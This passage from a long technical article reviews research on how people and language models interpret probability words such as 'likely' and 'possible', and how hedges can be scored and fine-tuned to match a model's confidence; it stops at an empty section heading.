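$$R_{it} = \mu + b_i + e_{it}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(R) = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

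Here μ is the average over everyone, b is the listener's lasting deviation from it, and e is the deviation that changes from one occasion to the next. If the two deviations are independent, r is the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. Suppose the standard deviation for "likely" is 13 points, as in the intelligence sentences, and r is 0.7. The lasting differences then have a standard deviation of 13 × √0.7, or about 11 points, and the occasion-to-occasion differences have one of 13 × √0.3, or about 7. Even perfect knowledge of each listener's habits would reduce the typical error only from 13 points to about 7.

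The evidence suggests that listeners differ substantially in lasting ways. Budescu and colleagues found that each person's answers for a word were stable across different climate sentences, but that answers varied widely between people. This fits Rapoport and colleagues' finding that curves stayed stable over a day or two.

Listeners' interpretations show signs of drift over longer periods. Sarafoglou, Giacobello and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, reanalysed an experiment on words for quantities, such as "most", "many" and "few". Sixty-three people read sentences like "Most of the gleerbs are fizzda", then read what percentage of gleerbs are fizzda, and judged whether the first sentence was true. The sentences used invented words so that expectations about real things wouldn't affect the judgments. Each person made 250 judgments and repeated the task about two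 weeks later.

Sarafoglou and colleagues found strong evidence that people's thresholds changed between the two sessions, although the researchers who ran the experiment had concluded that they were stable. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than another, was above 10³⁰⁴ in favour of a model in which the sessions could differ over one in which they could not. It was also very large (4 × 10²⁴) in favour of each person keeping the same order of thresholds.

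A huge Bayes factor shows that a change is real, but the change may be small. The no-change model was also strict, since it required each person's thresholds, vagueness and rate of careless errors to all stay the same. If probability words behave like quantity words, a program that learned a listener's lexicon could rely on the ranking of the words for longer than on their exact values.

### What changes a listener's estimate

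Some causes move nearly everyone's estimate in the same direction. A model can allow for these by using one adjusted lexicon for all listeners or by choosing different words. Only causes that affect some listeners but not others are a reason to treat listeners individually.

**How common the event is.** In experiments that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took the same expressions to mean higher probabilities when events were common than when they were rare. This effect might be strong for avalanches. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional forecasters in Scotland took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. A possible reason is that some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche high.

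Listeners' estimates move together when they all know roughly how common an event is, but diverge when their expectations differ. In the earlier calculation, listeners with two different priors interpreted "quite likely" as 0.75 and 0.83. A model could reduce this divergence only by finding out what a listener expects about the subject. A personal dictionary of probability words wouldn't be enough, because the same listener may have strong expectations about museums and none about avalanches.

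Listeners may interpret a hedge differently depending on how serious the event is and whether they think the speaker is being polite. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read "possible" as more probable when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that listeners take the hedge as tact and raise their estimate, since speakers hedge more when the consequences are serious. Speakers also hedge more with a manager or teacher than with an equal.

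Bad news shifts the average interpretation of an uncertainty word, which a lexicon could account for by listing separate values for bad news. But if one patient hears "possible" as tact and another hears it as doubt, they will interpret the same sentence differently. Ulmer and colleagues warn that people may assume language models have similar motives. A model that hedged only to report its confidence could then sound as if it were softening a diagnosis.

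The negative phrase "it is unlikely" and the positive phrase "there is a small possibility" convey similar probabilities but draw attention to different outcomes. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared such phrases in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the second experiment, 481 UK residents each responded to one of the two phrases. They estimated a probability, chose a reason that fitted a forecast, judged whether a scientist using the phrase in a discussion agreed with colleagues, and completed a forecast with a value from a graph of sea-level projections.

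| Result | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 24% | 19% |
| Standard deviation | 17 points | 15 points |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Chose a sea-level rise that no climate model had produced | 60% | 11% |

The difference in probability is small and can't explain the other rows, because the phrase with the higher probability sounded more like a denial. In another experiment, with 802 people, a numerical probability of 10–33%, like the positive phrase, drew attention to the possibility that the event would happen and suggested more agreement among scientists than "unlikely" did. The wording didn't affect how concerned people were.

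Phrases that convey the same probability can still lead people to act differently. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". Wintle and colleagues cite a similar result in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help as when its benefit was "quite uncertain", although other people gave the two phrases the same probability. A lexicon that records only decoded probabilities would treat the phrases in each pair as interchangeable.

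Since the change of focus affects most people in the same way, a writer can deal with it by choosing a different phrase, which may also reduce disagreement about the number. In Juanchich and colleagues' first experiment, with 301 people, the standard deviation was 13 points for "unlikely" and 9 for "a small possibility". In the intelligence sentences, it was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" and 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

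**Language and culture.** The pull towards 50% appeared in every sample of the 24-country survey, so it isn't limited to English or to American readers. Translation adds further differences. Chinese readers' interpretations of the IPCC's phrases have been further from the official definitions than British readers', and have varied more from person to person. A separate lexicon for each language can correct for differences in the average interpretation, but it can't remove the wider variation among readers of the same language.

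People who work with probabilities don't seem to agree more than others do on what expressions of uncertainty mean. In the Dutch survey, 226 people described themselves as statisticians or regularly did statistical analyses. Their average for every expression was within four points of everyone else's, and they varied nearly as much. The avalanche forecasters also matched the public on average but disagreed widely with one another. Even weather forecasters who have learned to pair certain phrases with certain numbers vary as much as other people when the context changes, according to research that Wintle and colleagues cite.

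Other easily observed traits are weak predictors of how a person will read a word. Wintle and colleagues found that political orientation had no effect on best values in the intelligence sentences. Some studies of IPCC phrases have linked people's answers to their ideology and their beliefs about climate change, but the 2009 experiment found no consistent pattern. Beliefs may therefore affect how people read "likely" on contested subjects but not elsewhere. To learn how a particular listener uses the word, a program would probably have to ask or observe that person.

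### Whether a published lexicon helps

Organisations usually respond to this disagreement by publishing a table of definitions. The US intelligence standard, ICD 203, defines "likely" as 55–80%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three other definitions: 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% at the IPCC and 60–90% at NATO. An 85% probability is therefore "likely" under these three definitions but not under ICD 203. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* recommends such a scale but notes that researchers consistently criticise using the words without numbers.

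Wintle and colleagues tested four ways of presenting the definitions. One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the full table, and a third could hold the mouse over a word to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". The main measure was the overlap between a person's range, from L₁ to U₁, and the official one, from L₂ to U₂:

$$\text{overlap} = 100 \times \frac{\min(U_1,U_2)-\max(L_1,L_2)}{\max(U_1,U_2)-\min(L_1,L_2)}$$

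If a listener takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points and together cover 19, so the overlap is 53%. The score is negative if the ranges don't meet.

The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the pop-up and 66% with brackets. The link and the pop-up helped little, partly because many people ignored them. Only 47% of the people with the link opened the table, and they opened it for about two of the eight sentences. About the same share used the pop-up, but for more of the sentences. Among people who used them at least once, the overlap was 44% for the table and 49% for the pop-up. These people may have been more careful readers, so the table may have helped less than those figures suggest.

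The IPCC studies show the same pattern at a lower level. The next table gives the percentage of best values that fell inside the official range. The figures for the US survey come from Wintle and colleagues, who compared their results with earlier ones.

| Sentences and readers | Words alone | Table available | Range printed beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC reports, US survey | 21% | 19% | 30% |
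| IPCC reports, 24 countries | not tested | 27% | 40% |
| US intelligence reports | 59% | 64% | 82% |

Printed ranges helped most with the extreme words. In the 24-country survey, the share of answers inside the official range rose from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely", but only from 37% to 43% for "unlikely". The printed ranges also made the meanings more similar across languages.

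The intelligence definitions had an advantage, because 55–80% already contains the average person's idea of "likely". They also give both ends of each range and don't overlap. The IPCC defines "likely" only as above 66%, which leaves readers to work out whether it includes the probabilities that also count as "very likely". Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing "66–100%" instead of "> 66%" brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

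Printing narrower ranges can make readers' interpretations more precise. Budescu and colleagues printed the IPCC's full ranges for one group and narrower ones for another. People's own ranges for "very likely" were typically 23 points wide in the first group and 11 in the second. Budescu therefore recommends that authors print a range every time and narrow it when the evidence allows, for example to "likely (65%–75%)". A language model could do the same with its intrinsic confidence if its estimate were precise enough.

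Printing a number doesn't seem to teach people a new meaning for the word, at least not quickly. After participants had read the intelligence sentences, Wintle and colleagues asked them what the phrases meant to them personally. Those who had just seen the official ranges, or had access to them, gave much the same answers on average as those who had seen only words. Participants read only eight sentences, and regular users of one system might learn more. But if a model explains its lexicon once, or puts it behind a link, most people will probably go on reading "likely" in their own way.

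## What language models mean by their own hedges

Like people, language models have their own habits in using probability words, which they learn from their training text. Researchers can test a model as a listener, by asking it what probability a word conveys, or as a speaker, by measuring how confident it is when it uses the word in its own answers. A model may do well on one test and badly on the other.

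### The numbers models give to words

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give the probability, from 0 to 100, of an event described by each of 11 expressions, ranging from "impossible" to "certain". Eleven models were from OpenAI, including GPT-5.5, and three were Claude 4.5 models from Anthropic. The other five were open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Each model answered ten times per expression, and Petridis and colleagues compared the averages with a benchmark that pools 20 studies of people.

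The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave similar values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People's answers for "possible" tend to fall into two groups, one near zero and the other near 50, so few people give an answer close to the average of 37.

Apart from those three fixed points, models tended to give higher numbers than people. The size of the shift can be worked out from pairs of opposites. If "likely" and "unlikely" were mirror images, their average values μ would add up to 100, and this gap would be zero:

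$$D = \mu(\text{unlikely}) + \mu(\text{likely}) - 100$$

The gap was −15 for people and −4.3 for models, so the models' two averages were 10.7 points higher in total, or about five points per word. The same calculation gives just under four points per word for "improbable" and "probable". Petridis and colleagues also checked whether negative words were inflated more than positive ones. The extra inflation averaged 2.1 points, which they consider only suggestive.

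If a model used "unlikely" to mean a 25% chance and its readers took it to mean 20%, they would underestimate the risk of a side effect or the chance of a recovery. But a five-point shift is small compared with the variation between readers, whose estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 21 points in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. Adjusting the model's lexicon could also correct a shift that is the same for every reader.

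Asking the models to explain their numbers made most of them more consistent from one attempt to the next, but it increased the disagreement between models. It also produced some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50% or 90%. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%, because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

### From a number to a word and back

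A speaker has to turn a probability into a word, so Petridis and colleagues also tested that direction. They drew 30 whole numbers between 0 and 100, asked each model for a word that fitted each number, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the word meant. If 82 became "very likely" and "very likely" became 90, the error was 8. They repeated this five times for each number.

A model that always came back with 50 would have an average error of 25. A model that only ever returns k different numbers can't reach zero either. At best, its k values sit in the middle of k equal bands, each 100/k wide, and a number is on average a quarter of a band's width from the middle:

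$$\text{smallest possible error} = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}$$

GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, so its error had to be at least 1.7; it was 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 6.6, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error of 15.0. Four models (GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) had errors of 26 to 28, so they would have done better by answering 50 every time.

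The best models can therefore turn a given probability into a word without losing much information. But a model can use such words consistently and still mean something different by them than its readers do. It may also hedge poorly in ordinary answers, where its wording has to match its own confidence instead of a number it was given.

### When a model's own knowledge changes its reading

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, used sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thinks rain is. Ninety-four people judged 14 uncertainty expressions applied to statements that a stranger couldn't check, such as that someone's boss has two pets. Ten models then did the same task, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3 70B.

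Each answer's score was the percentage of human answers that gave the same number, in steps of five, for that expression. Individual people averaged 17.6, GPT-4 24.4 and Gemini 25.4. Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than the average person. Models can score higher than people on this measure by staying close to the most common answer. Their answers varied much less than people's, so they imitate an average listener better than they show how much listeners differ. *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2024) covers 23 phrases in investment and medical settings. According to Belem and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 differed from people no more than people differ from one another.

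The models did worse on statements they could correctly classify as true or false. Sonia's belief about the capital of Peru doesn't depend on what the capital is, yet the six best models gave estimates that averaged 7 points lower when the trivia statement was false. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. Belem and colleagues repeated the test with 400 science statements, and nine of the ten models again showed a significant gap, between 6 and 17 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

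A listener who wants to know whether a claim is true should combine the speaker's hedge with everything else they know, as the designer with the museum poster did in the earlier Bayesian calculation. The mistake here is letting that other knowledge change the estimate of what Sonia thinks.

This confusion matters when a model replaces a human reader. If a model rates how confident "The museum possibly opened in 1908" sounds, and it has learned that 1908 is right, the rating may be too high. The same problem can change a hedge when a model rewrites text. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two similar passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity causes climate change, but mentioned only a "possible link" between vaccination and autism. The second headline is closer to the truth about vaccines, but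 it understates how confident the scientists in the passage were.

### Pronouns, translation and data

In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024; final version in *npj Complexity*, 2026), Tang, Shen and Kejriwal compared five models with a survey of 123 people on 17 expressions of uncertainty. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama 2 models and ERNIE-4, which was trained mostly on Chinese text. The models and people differed significantly on 13 of the expressions, according to Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article from the researchers' institute.

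That count measures how often a difference was detectable, not how large it was. GPT-4 put "likely" at around 80%, compared with 65% for people, but its median matched theirs on "almost certain" and "about even". Belem and colleagues found that GPT-4's averages were within 5 points of people's across their 14 expressions, so the 15-point gap on "likely" isn't typical of how GPT-4 reads these expressions.

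Sentences about "he" or "she" produced less varied estimates than gender-neutral ones. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, writes that changing "he" to "she" often made the estimates more rigid. Tang and colleagues' 2024 results don't support that stronger claim, since they showed no clear difference between male and female subjects. Ballon also attributes the effect to using a gendered word at all, rather than to which gender it was.

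Changing the prompts from English to Chinese had larger effects. The median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. Translation may explain much of this, because a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which suggests that something is probably true. A lexicon for another language would therefore need its own measurements, even for the same model.

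Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose words based on data. In one question, it saw the heights of 20 specimens and had to say how likely another from the same population was to be below 99, choosing from "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" and "almost certainly not". Twelve of the 20 heights were below 99, which suggests a probability of about 60%. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four measures of consistency, but it tended to keep the same word when the probability changed. Step-by-step reasoning clearly improved only one of the four measures.

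### Scoring whether hedges follow confidence

In ordinary answers, the model's intrinsic confidence is the probability its words should express. The usual score for how well the two match is conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which builds on Yona and colleagues' faithfulness score. For an answer with one claim, the faithfulness score is F = 1 − |D − C|, where D is a judge model's rating of how decisive the wording is and C is the intrinsic confidence.

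To compute cMFG, sort the answers into ten bands by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average F within each band, and average the ten results:

$$\mathrm{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{1}{|B_b|}\sum_{i\in B_b}F_i$$

Here B_b is the set of answers in band b. Every band has equal weight, however many answers it contains. Refusals don't count, because they contain no claim to score.

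Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence. This is right for a model that always sounds certain, but not for every such model. If confidence is spread evenly within the bands and every answer has the same decisiveness d, the score is

$$1-\int_0^1|d-c|\,dc = 1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

The table gives the result for this and other ways of hedging.

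| Decisiveness of the answers | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.50 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 at random | 0.67 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Equal to the confidence | 1.00 |

A model that presented every claim as 50% likely to be true would score 0.75, although a listener could not use its hedges to decide which claims to check. A rise in score from 0.5 to 0.7 can therefore mean that the model's hedges track its confidence better, or only that it hedges more. Distinguishing the two also requires checking whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

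### What happens when a prompt asks for hedges

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested how well the decisiveness of answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini matched the models' confidence. With the ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked them to hedge uncertain answers, Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on questions about obscure people and works, the best result in the study. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered its score to 0.53, while GPT-4 did best with the examples, scoring 0.63. Even in the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly related to confidence. Models hedged some answers they gave consistently and stated others without hedging when their samples disagreed.

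*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona et al., 2025) extended this to ten datasets and 16 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and open-weight models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 families. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best prompt for each dataset. The second range is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best prompt after seeing the scores. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was between −0.22 and 0.23.

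Methods that improve factual calibration didn't reliably help. Adjusting a model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are, raised cMFG in 8 of 16 comparisons. Making the model list facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence lowered scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. A method can make a confidence estimate more accurate while leaving the words in the answer unrelated to it.

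Liu and colleagues then prompted models to reflect on their own confidence, for example by describing them as highly aware of it. These prompts raised cMFG by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over answers from prompts that simply asked for hedging. This preference doesn't show that people could use the wording to tell right answers from wrong ones.

All these scores also depend on the judge model. When Liu and colleagues compared sentence-level decisiveness scores with average human ratings of the hedges, the correlation was 0.67 for their own judge and prompt but only 0.21 for the original scoring method. Their judge's scores are much noisier for single answers than for averages. In a later check by Liu and Cohan, its average score for sentences with "likely" was 0.71, close to the human median of 0.70.

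### Whether models have consistent meanings of their own

Low faithfulness scores could mean only that models have consistent habits of their own, such as using "perhaps" for high confidence. Liu and Cohan tested for such habits with marker internal confidence (MIC), the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences in which a model uses a given marker:

$$\mathrm{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\ni\,E} C(s)$$

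Here E is the marker, C(s) is the model's confidence in sentence s, and S is the number of sentences that contain the marker. If a model writes "likely" in four sentences with confidences of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the MIC of "likely" is 0.75. The definition doesn't use people's interpretations of the marker or the correct answers. Sentences without a hedge form their own category.

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets. The models were three Gemini models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and its Mini and Nano versions, five Qwen3 models and two Llama 3 models. They prompted the models for short answers with at most one marker per sentence. They turned reasoning off, or set it to the minimum where it couldn't be turned off. The table shows some of the values for Qwen3-32B.

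| Marker | Obscure people and works | Spotting false answers | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "presumably" | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The hedges are mostly in a sensible order, but confidence depends more on the subject than on the word. "Possibly" in a science answer goes with higher confidence (0.86) than "probably" in an answer about an obscure person (0.66), so a listener who relied on the words would rank these two answers in the wrong order.

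The average confidence behind a word would vary somewhat between subjects even if a model used the word consistently. In the earlier calculation, the average behind "quite likely" rose from 0.75 to 0.83 only because high confidence was more common. But across all 11 datasets, Qwen3-32B's average for "likely" ranged from 0.57 to 0.96, so the model must use the word both for answers that barely half of its samples support and for answers that nearly all of them support.

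Liu and Cohan estimated each marker's MIC on one set of questions and used it to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with that marker. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 for new questions from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 for questions from a different one.

They also measured how far apart a model's markers are within a dataset, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the MICs divided by their mean. For the five markers in the first column of the table, the standard deviation is about 0.06 and the mean is 0.59, so the coefficient is about 0.10. The averages for whole models ran from 0.08 to 0.29. (The paper's text gives 0.17 to 0.29, which leaves out the lower values in its own table.)

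Liu and Cohan read all of these values as low, but the highest aren't obviously low. A model with four markers at 0.40, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95 would have a coefficient of variation of 0.30, and most people would call those four distinct meanings. Llama 3.1 8B had a coefficient of 0.29, so its larger problem is that its markers' values change between datasets, not that they are too similar. The markers of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at 0.08, changed little between datasets, but each model's markers all stood for nearly the same confidence.

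A listener could still use the words if their order stayed the same across datasets. The rank correlation of the markers between pairs of datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, but it fell for 11 models when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences.

| Model | Error on same dataset | Error on other datasets | Spread of markers | Rank correlation | Without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
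| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

For most models, much of the apparent agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Whether GPT-5 hedges at all is a fairly dependable sign of its confidence, but its choice of hedge is much less informative. Larger models in the study generally had smaller errors but not more distinct markers. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, but this pattern gives little reason to assume that greater capability alone would fix the problem.

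The prompts that raised faithfulness scores in *MetaFaith* didn't separate the markers either. Liu and Cohan tried such a prompt on four models, and the spread of the markers fell in all four, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt may make models hedge more in general, which would raise cMFG, as the coin-toss example shows, without making one hedge more informative than another.

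Some apparent failures may come from the way the study measures confidence. Qwen3-32B wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade", and none of its other samples contradicted the birthplace, so the study scored its confidence as 1.00. A model that guesses the capital whenever it doesn't know a birthplace would give consistent answers and still be right to hedge. The list of markers also includes "often", as in GPT-5's statement that colder oceans "are often more hostile" to algae. There the word describes frequency and needn't express doubt.

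### Fitting a value to each marker from correct answers

If a model's words don't have their usual values, one can estimate new values from its record of right and wrong answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, began with a human lexicon of 115 markers drawn from psychological studies. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to hedge, with five worked examples and a list of markers in the prompt, and looked up each marker's value in the lexicon. These values separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school maths, where they did worse than chance.

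Their method, VOCAL, replaces the human values with ones fitted to each model. Let z be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if not, and let c be the average value of the markers in the answer. VOCAL chooses the markers' values to minimise the average of

$$-z\log c-(1-z)\log(1-c)$$

This is the log score from earlier with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Suppose every answer has one marker. If a marker with value c appears in n answers, k of them correct, its total is −k log c − (n − k) log(1 − c), which is smallest at c = k/n. For example, if a model writes "quite likely" in 40 answers and is right in 26 of them, the phrase gets a value of 26/40 = 0.65.

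The values of rare markers can be unreliable. If "virtually certain" appeared twice and both answers were right, its value would be 1. VOCAL therefore penalizes large differences in value between markers with similar meanings. This pulls the value of "virtually certain" towards those of similar phrases unless there is enough evidence to separate them.

Duan and colleagues report that the fitted values predict correctness better than other methods that need only one answer, and about as well as methods that need several. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation*, a 2025 comparison of 80 models, found that uncertainty estimates based on the models' wording were better than those based on stated numbers or token probabilities.

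These results concern correctness, so they are compatible with the low faithfulness scores. VOCAL's values describe how often a model is right when it uses a word, whereas MIC describes how consistently it gives the same answer. If a model's "likely" answers have an average intrinsic confidence of 0.96 but only 60% of them are correct, VOCAL assigns the word a value of 0.60, which is the number a listener needs to decide whether to trust the answer.

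### Whether a private vocabulary would help a listener

Qwen3-32B's "likely" has a value of 0.63 for obscure facts and 0.96 for school science. The museum designer decodes it as 0.73, the average in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, and so always pays 20 euros to check. We assume for simplicity that the model is right as often as its samples agree. Printing an obscure fact unchecked would then cost 37 euros on average, so checking is the right choice. Printing a science fact unchecked would cost only 4 euros on average, so the designer wastes an average of 16 euros on each check.

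The designer couldn't solve this by privately assigning a single value to "likely". The average of the two values is about 0.80, which is wrong for both subjects and is the point where checking and printing cost the same. The designer would need a separate lexicon for each subject and would have to know which one applied. People are unlikely to go to this trouble, since many of Wintle and colleagues' participants ignored even a link to a single table of definitions.

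Software could instead translate the model's markers, either by looking each one up in a fitted lexicon and showing the reader a number, or by replacing it with a marker that people decode as that number. Fitting the lexicon requires enough questions with known answers from each subject, and new measurements whenever the model changes. A lexicon also can't recover distinctions that the model's wording doesn't make. If "likely" and "probably" both mark answers that are right 65% of the time, but some of those answers are almost certain and others are guesses, the reader can't use a lexicon to find out which are which. The model would have to choose its words differently, which is what fine-tuning aims to achieve.

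## Training words to follow the model's own confidence

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change how a model words its answers. In most attempts to match a model's hedges to its confidence, researchers estimate how confident the model is in an answer, look up a marker for that confidence in a lexicon, and fine-tune the model to write the answer with that marker. The trained model can then hedge in one pass, without first answering each user's question 20 times to estimate its confidence. No listener takes part in the training, so its only information about how listeners interpret the markers comes from the lexicon.

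### Early versions of the recipe

The oldest versions are now mainly of historical interest. Mielke and colleagues trained a separate program to predict the probability that their chatbot's answer was right. A control code, a special token in the chatbot's input, then made it express ignorance, doubt or confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, had GPT-3 write a confidence level, such as "high confidence", after its answers to arithmetic questions. The target was the model's average accuracy on questions of the same type, so if GPT-3 got 60% of them right, the target was 60% for each one, easy or hard.

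In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) gave each answer its own target. They sampled four answers per trivia question from Google's Gemini 1.0 models and estimated the confidence of each with the true-or-false question described earlier. To aim for factual calibration, they then corrected these estimates with isotonic regression, which uses questions with known answers to fit a non-decreasing curve from raw confidence to accuracy. If answers with a raw confidence of 0.90 are right 75% of the time, 0.90 becomes 0.75, which the lexicon translates as "likely" or "very good chance".

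On new questions from the same trivia sets, the fine-tuned models' hedges matched their accuracy well. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the confidence estimates were poor even after correction. The method depends on those estimates, so Chaudhry and colleagues left that set out of the fine-tuning.

They scored the hedges by converting each one back into a number with the lexicon used in training. A good score therefore shows that a model uses its phrases as the lexicon defines them, but not that people read them that way. Lexicons also differ, with "likely" covering 0.75–0.86 in this one and 0.55–0.70 in Eikema and colleagues' table. Two models could each be perfectly calibrated by their own lexicon, yet the museum designer, who prints without checking above 0.80, should phone to check one model's "likely" but not the other's, which narrowly clears that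 threshold.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema and colleagues aim at intrinsic confidence instead of accuracy, so their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), needs no correct answers. It builds each training example in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split it into assertions.
3. Estimate the confidence of each assertion as the share of other sampled answers that don't contradict it.
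4. Add the hedge that the lexicon gives for that confidence.
5. Join the hedged assertions into a new answer.

They do this for ten samples per question, estimating the confidence of each from the other nine. Suppose eight of ten answers about the museum give 1908, one gives 1912 and one gives 1921. For each 1908 answer, seven of the other nine agree, so the confidence is 0.78 and the example reads "It is quite likely that the museum opened in 1908". None of the other nine agrees with 1912, so that example reads "It is impossible that the museum opened in 1912".

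The training data deliberately includes the rare answers. Adding hedges to the samples leaves their answers unchanged, so eight in ten still give 1908. A model that learned to reproduce these examples exactly would give each answer as often as before. In practice, Eikema and colleagues balance the examples across bands of confidence, which may change the proportions slightly. They sampled answers before and after training and found little change in how often each distinct answer appeared.

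Either another language model writes the hedge into the answer sentence, or a template adds it as a second sentence, such as "It is quite likely." The training set had 5,654 questions from PopQA, which asks about obscure people and works. Building both versions of the data took 15 hours, and fine-tuning a model took about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor. The table gives results on other PopQA questions, scored with cMFG, which measures how closely decisiveness follows confidence.

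| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | FUT, hedge woven in | FUT, hedge added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

With woven-in hedges, the 13B model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other trivia sets. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points on any of the three sets.

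A model that called every claim 50% likely would score 0.75, so the best of these results are less impressive than they look. But the fine-tuned models do vary their hedges. OLMo 2 13B used all nine hedges on the test questions, but 34% of its answers contained "impossible" and another 20% contained "almost impossible".

Those answers are faithful by the lexicon's standard, but a listener would find them odd. If someone asks who directed a film and the model answers that it is almost impossible that a certain person did, they learn only who probably didn't. Juanchich and colleagues' results on negative phrases suggest that a listener may take such an answer as a denial instead of a weak guess. The accuracy figure doesn't reveal this problem, because it counts an answer as right if the correct name appears anywhere in it, even after "it is impossible that".

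The two studies differ on where the hedge should go. Chaudhry and colleagues found the lowest calibration error with the hedge at the end. They explain that a model writes from left to right, so an early hedge can influence the answer that follows. Eikema and colleagues also found that hedges at the end changed the answers least, but hedges woven into the answer gave better faithfulness scores. Part of that gap in faithfulness may come from the scoring. With hedges at the end, 196 of 932 answers scored below 0.5, and 72% of those contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". A judge could easily misread an answer that names a director and then adds "It is impossible."

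### Who plays the listener in FUT

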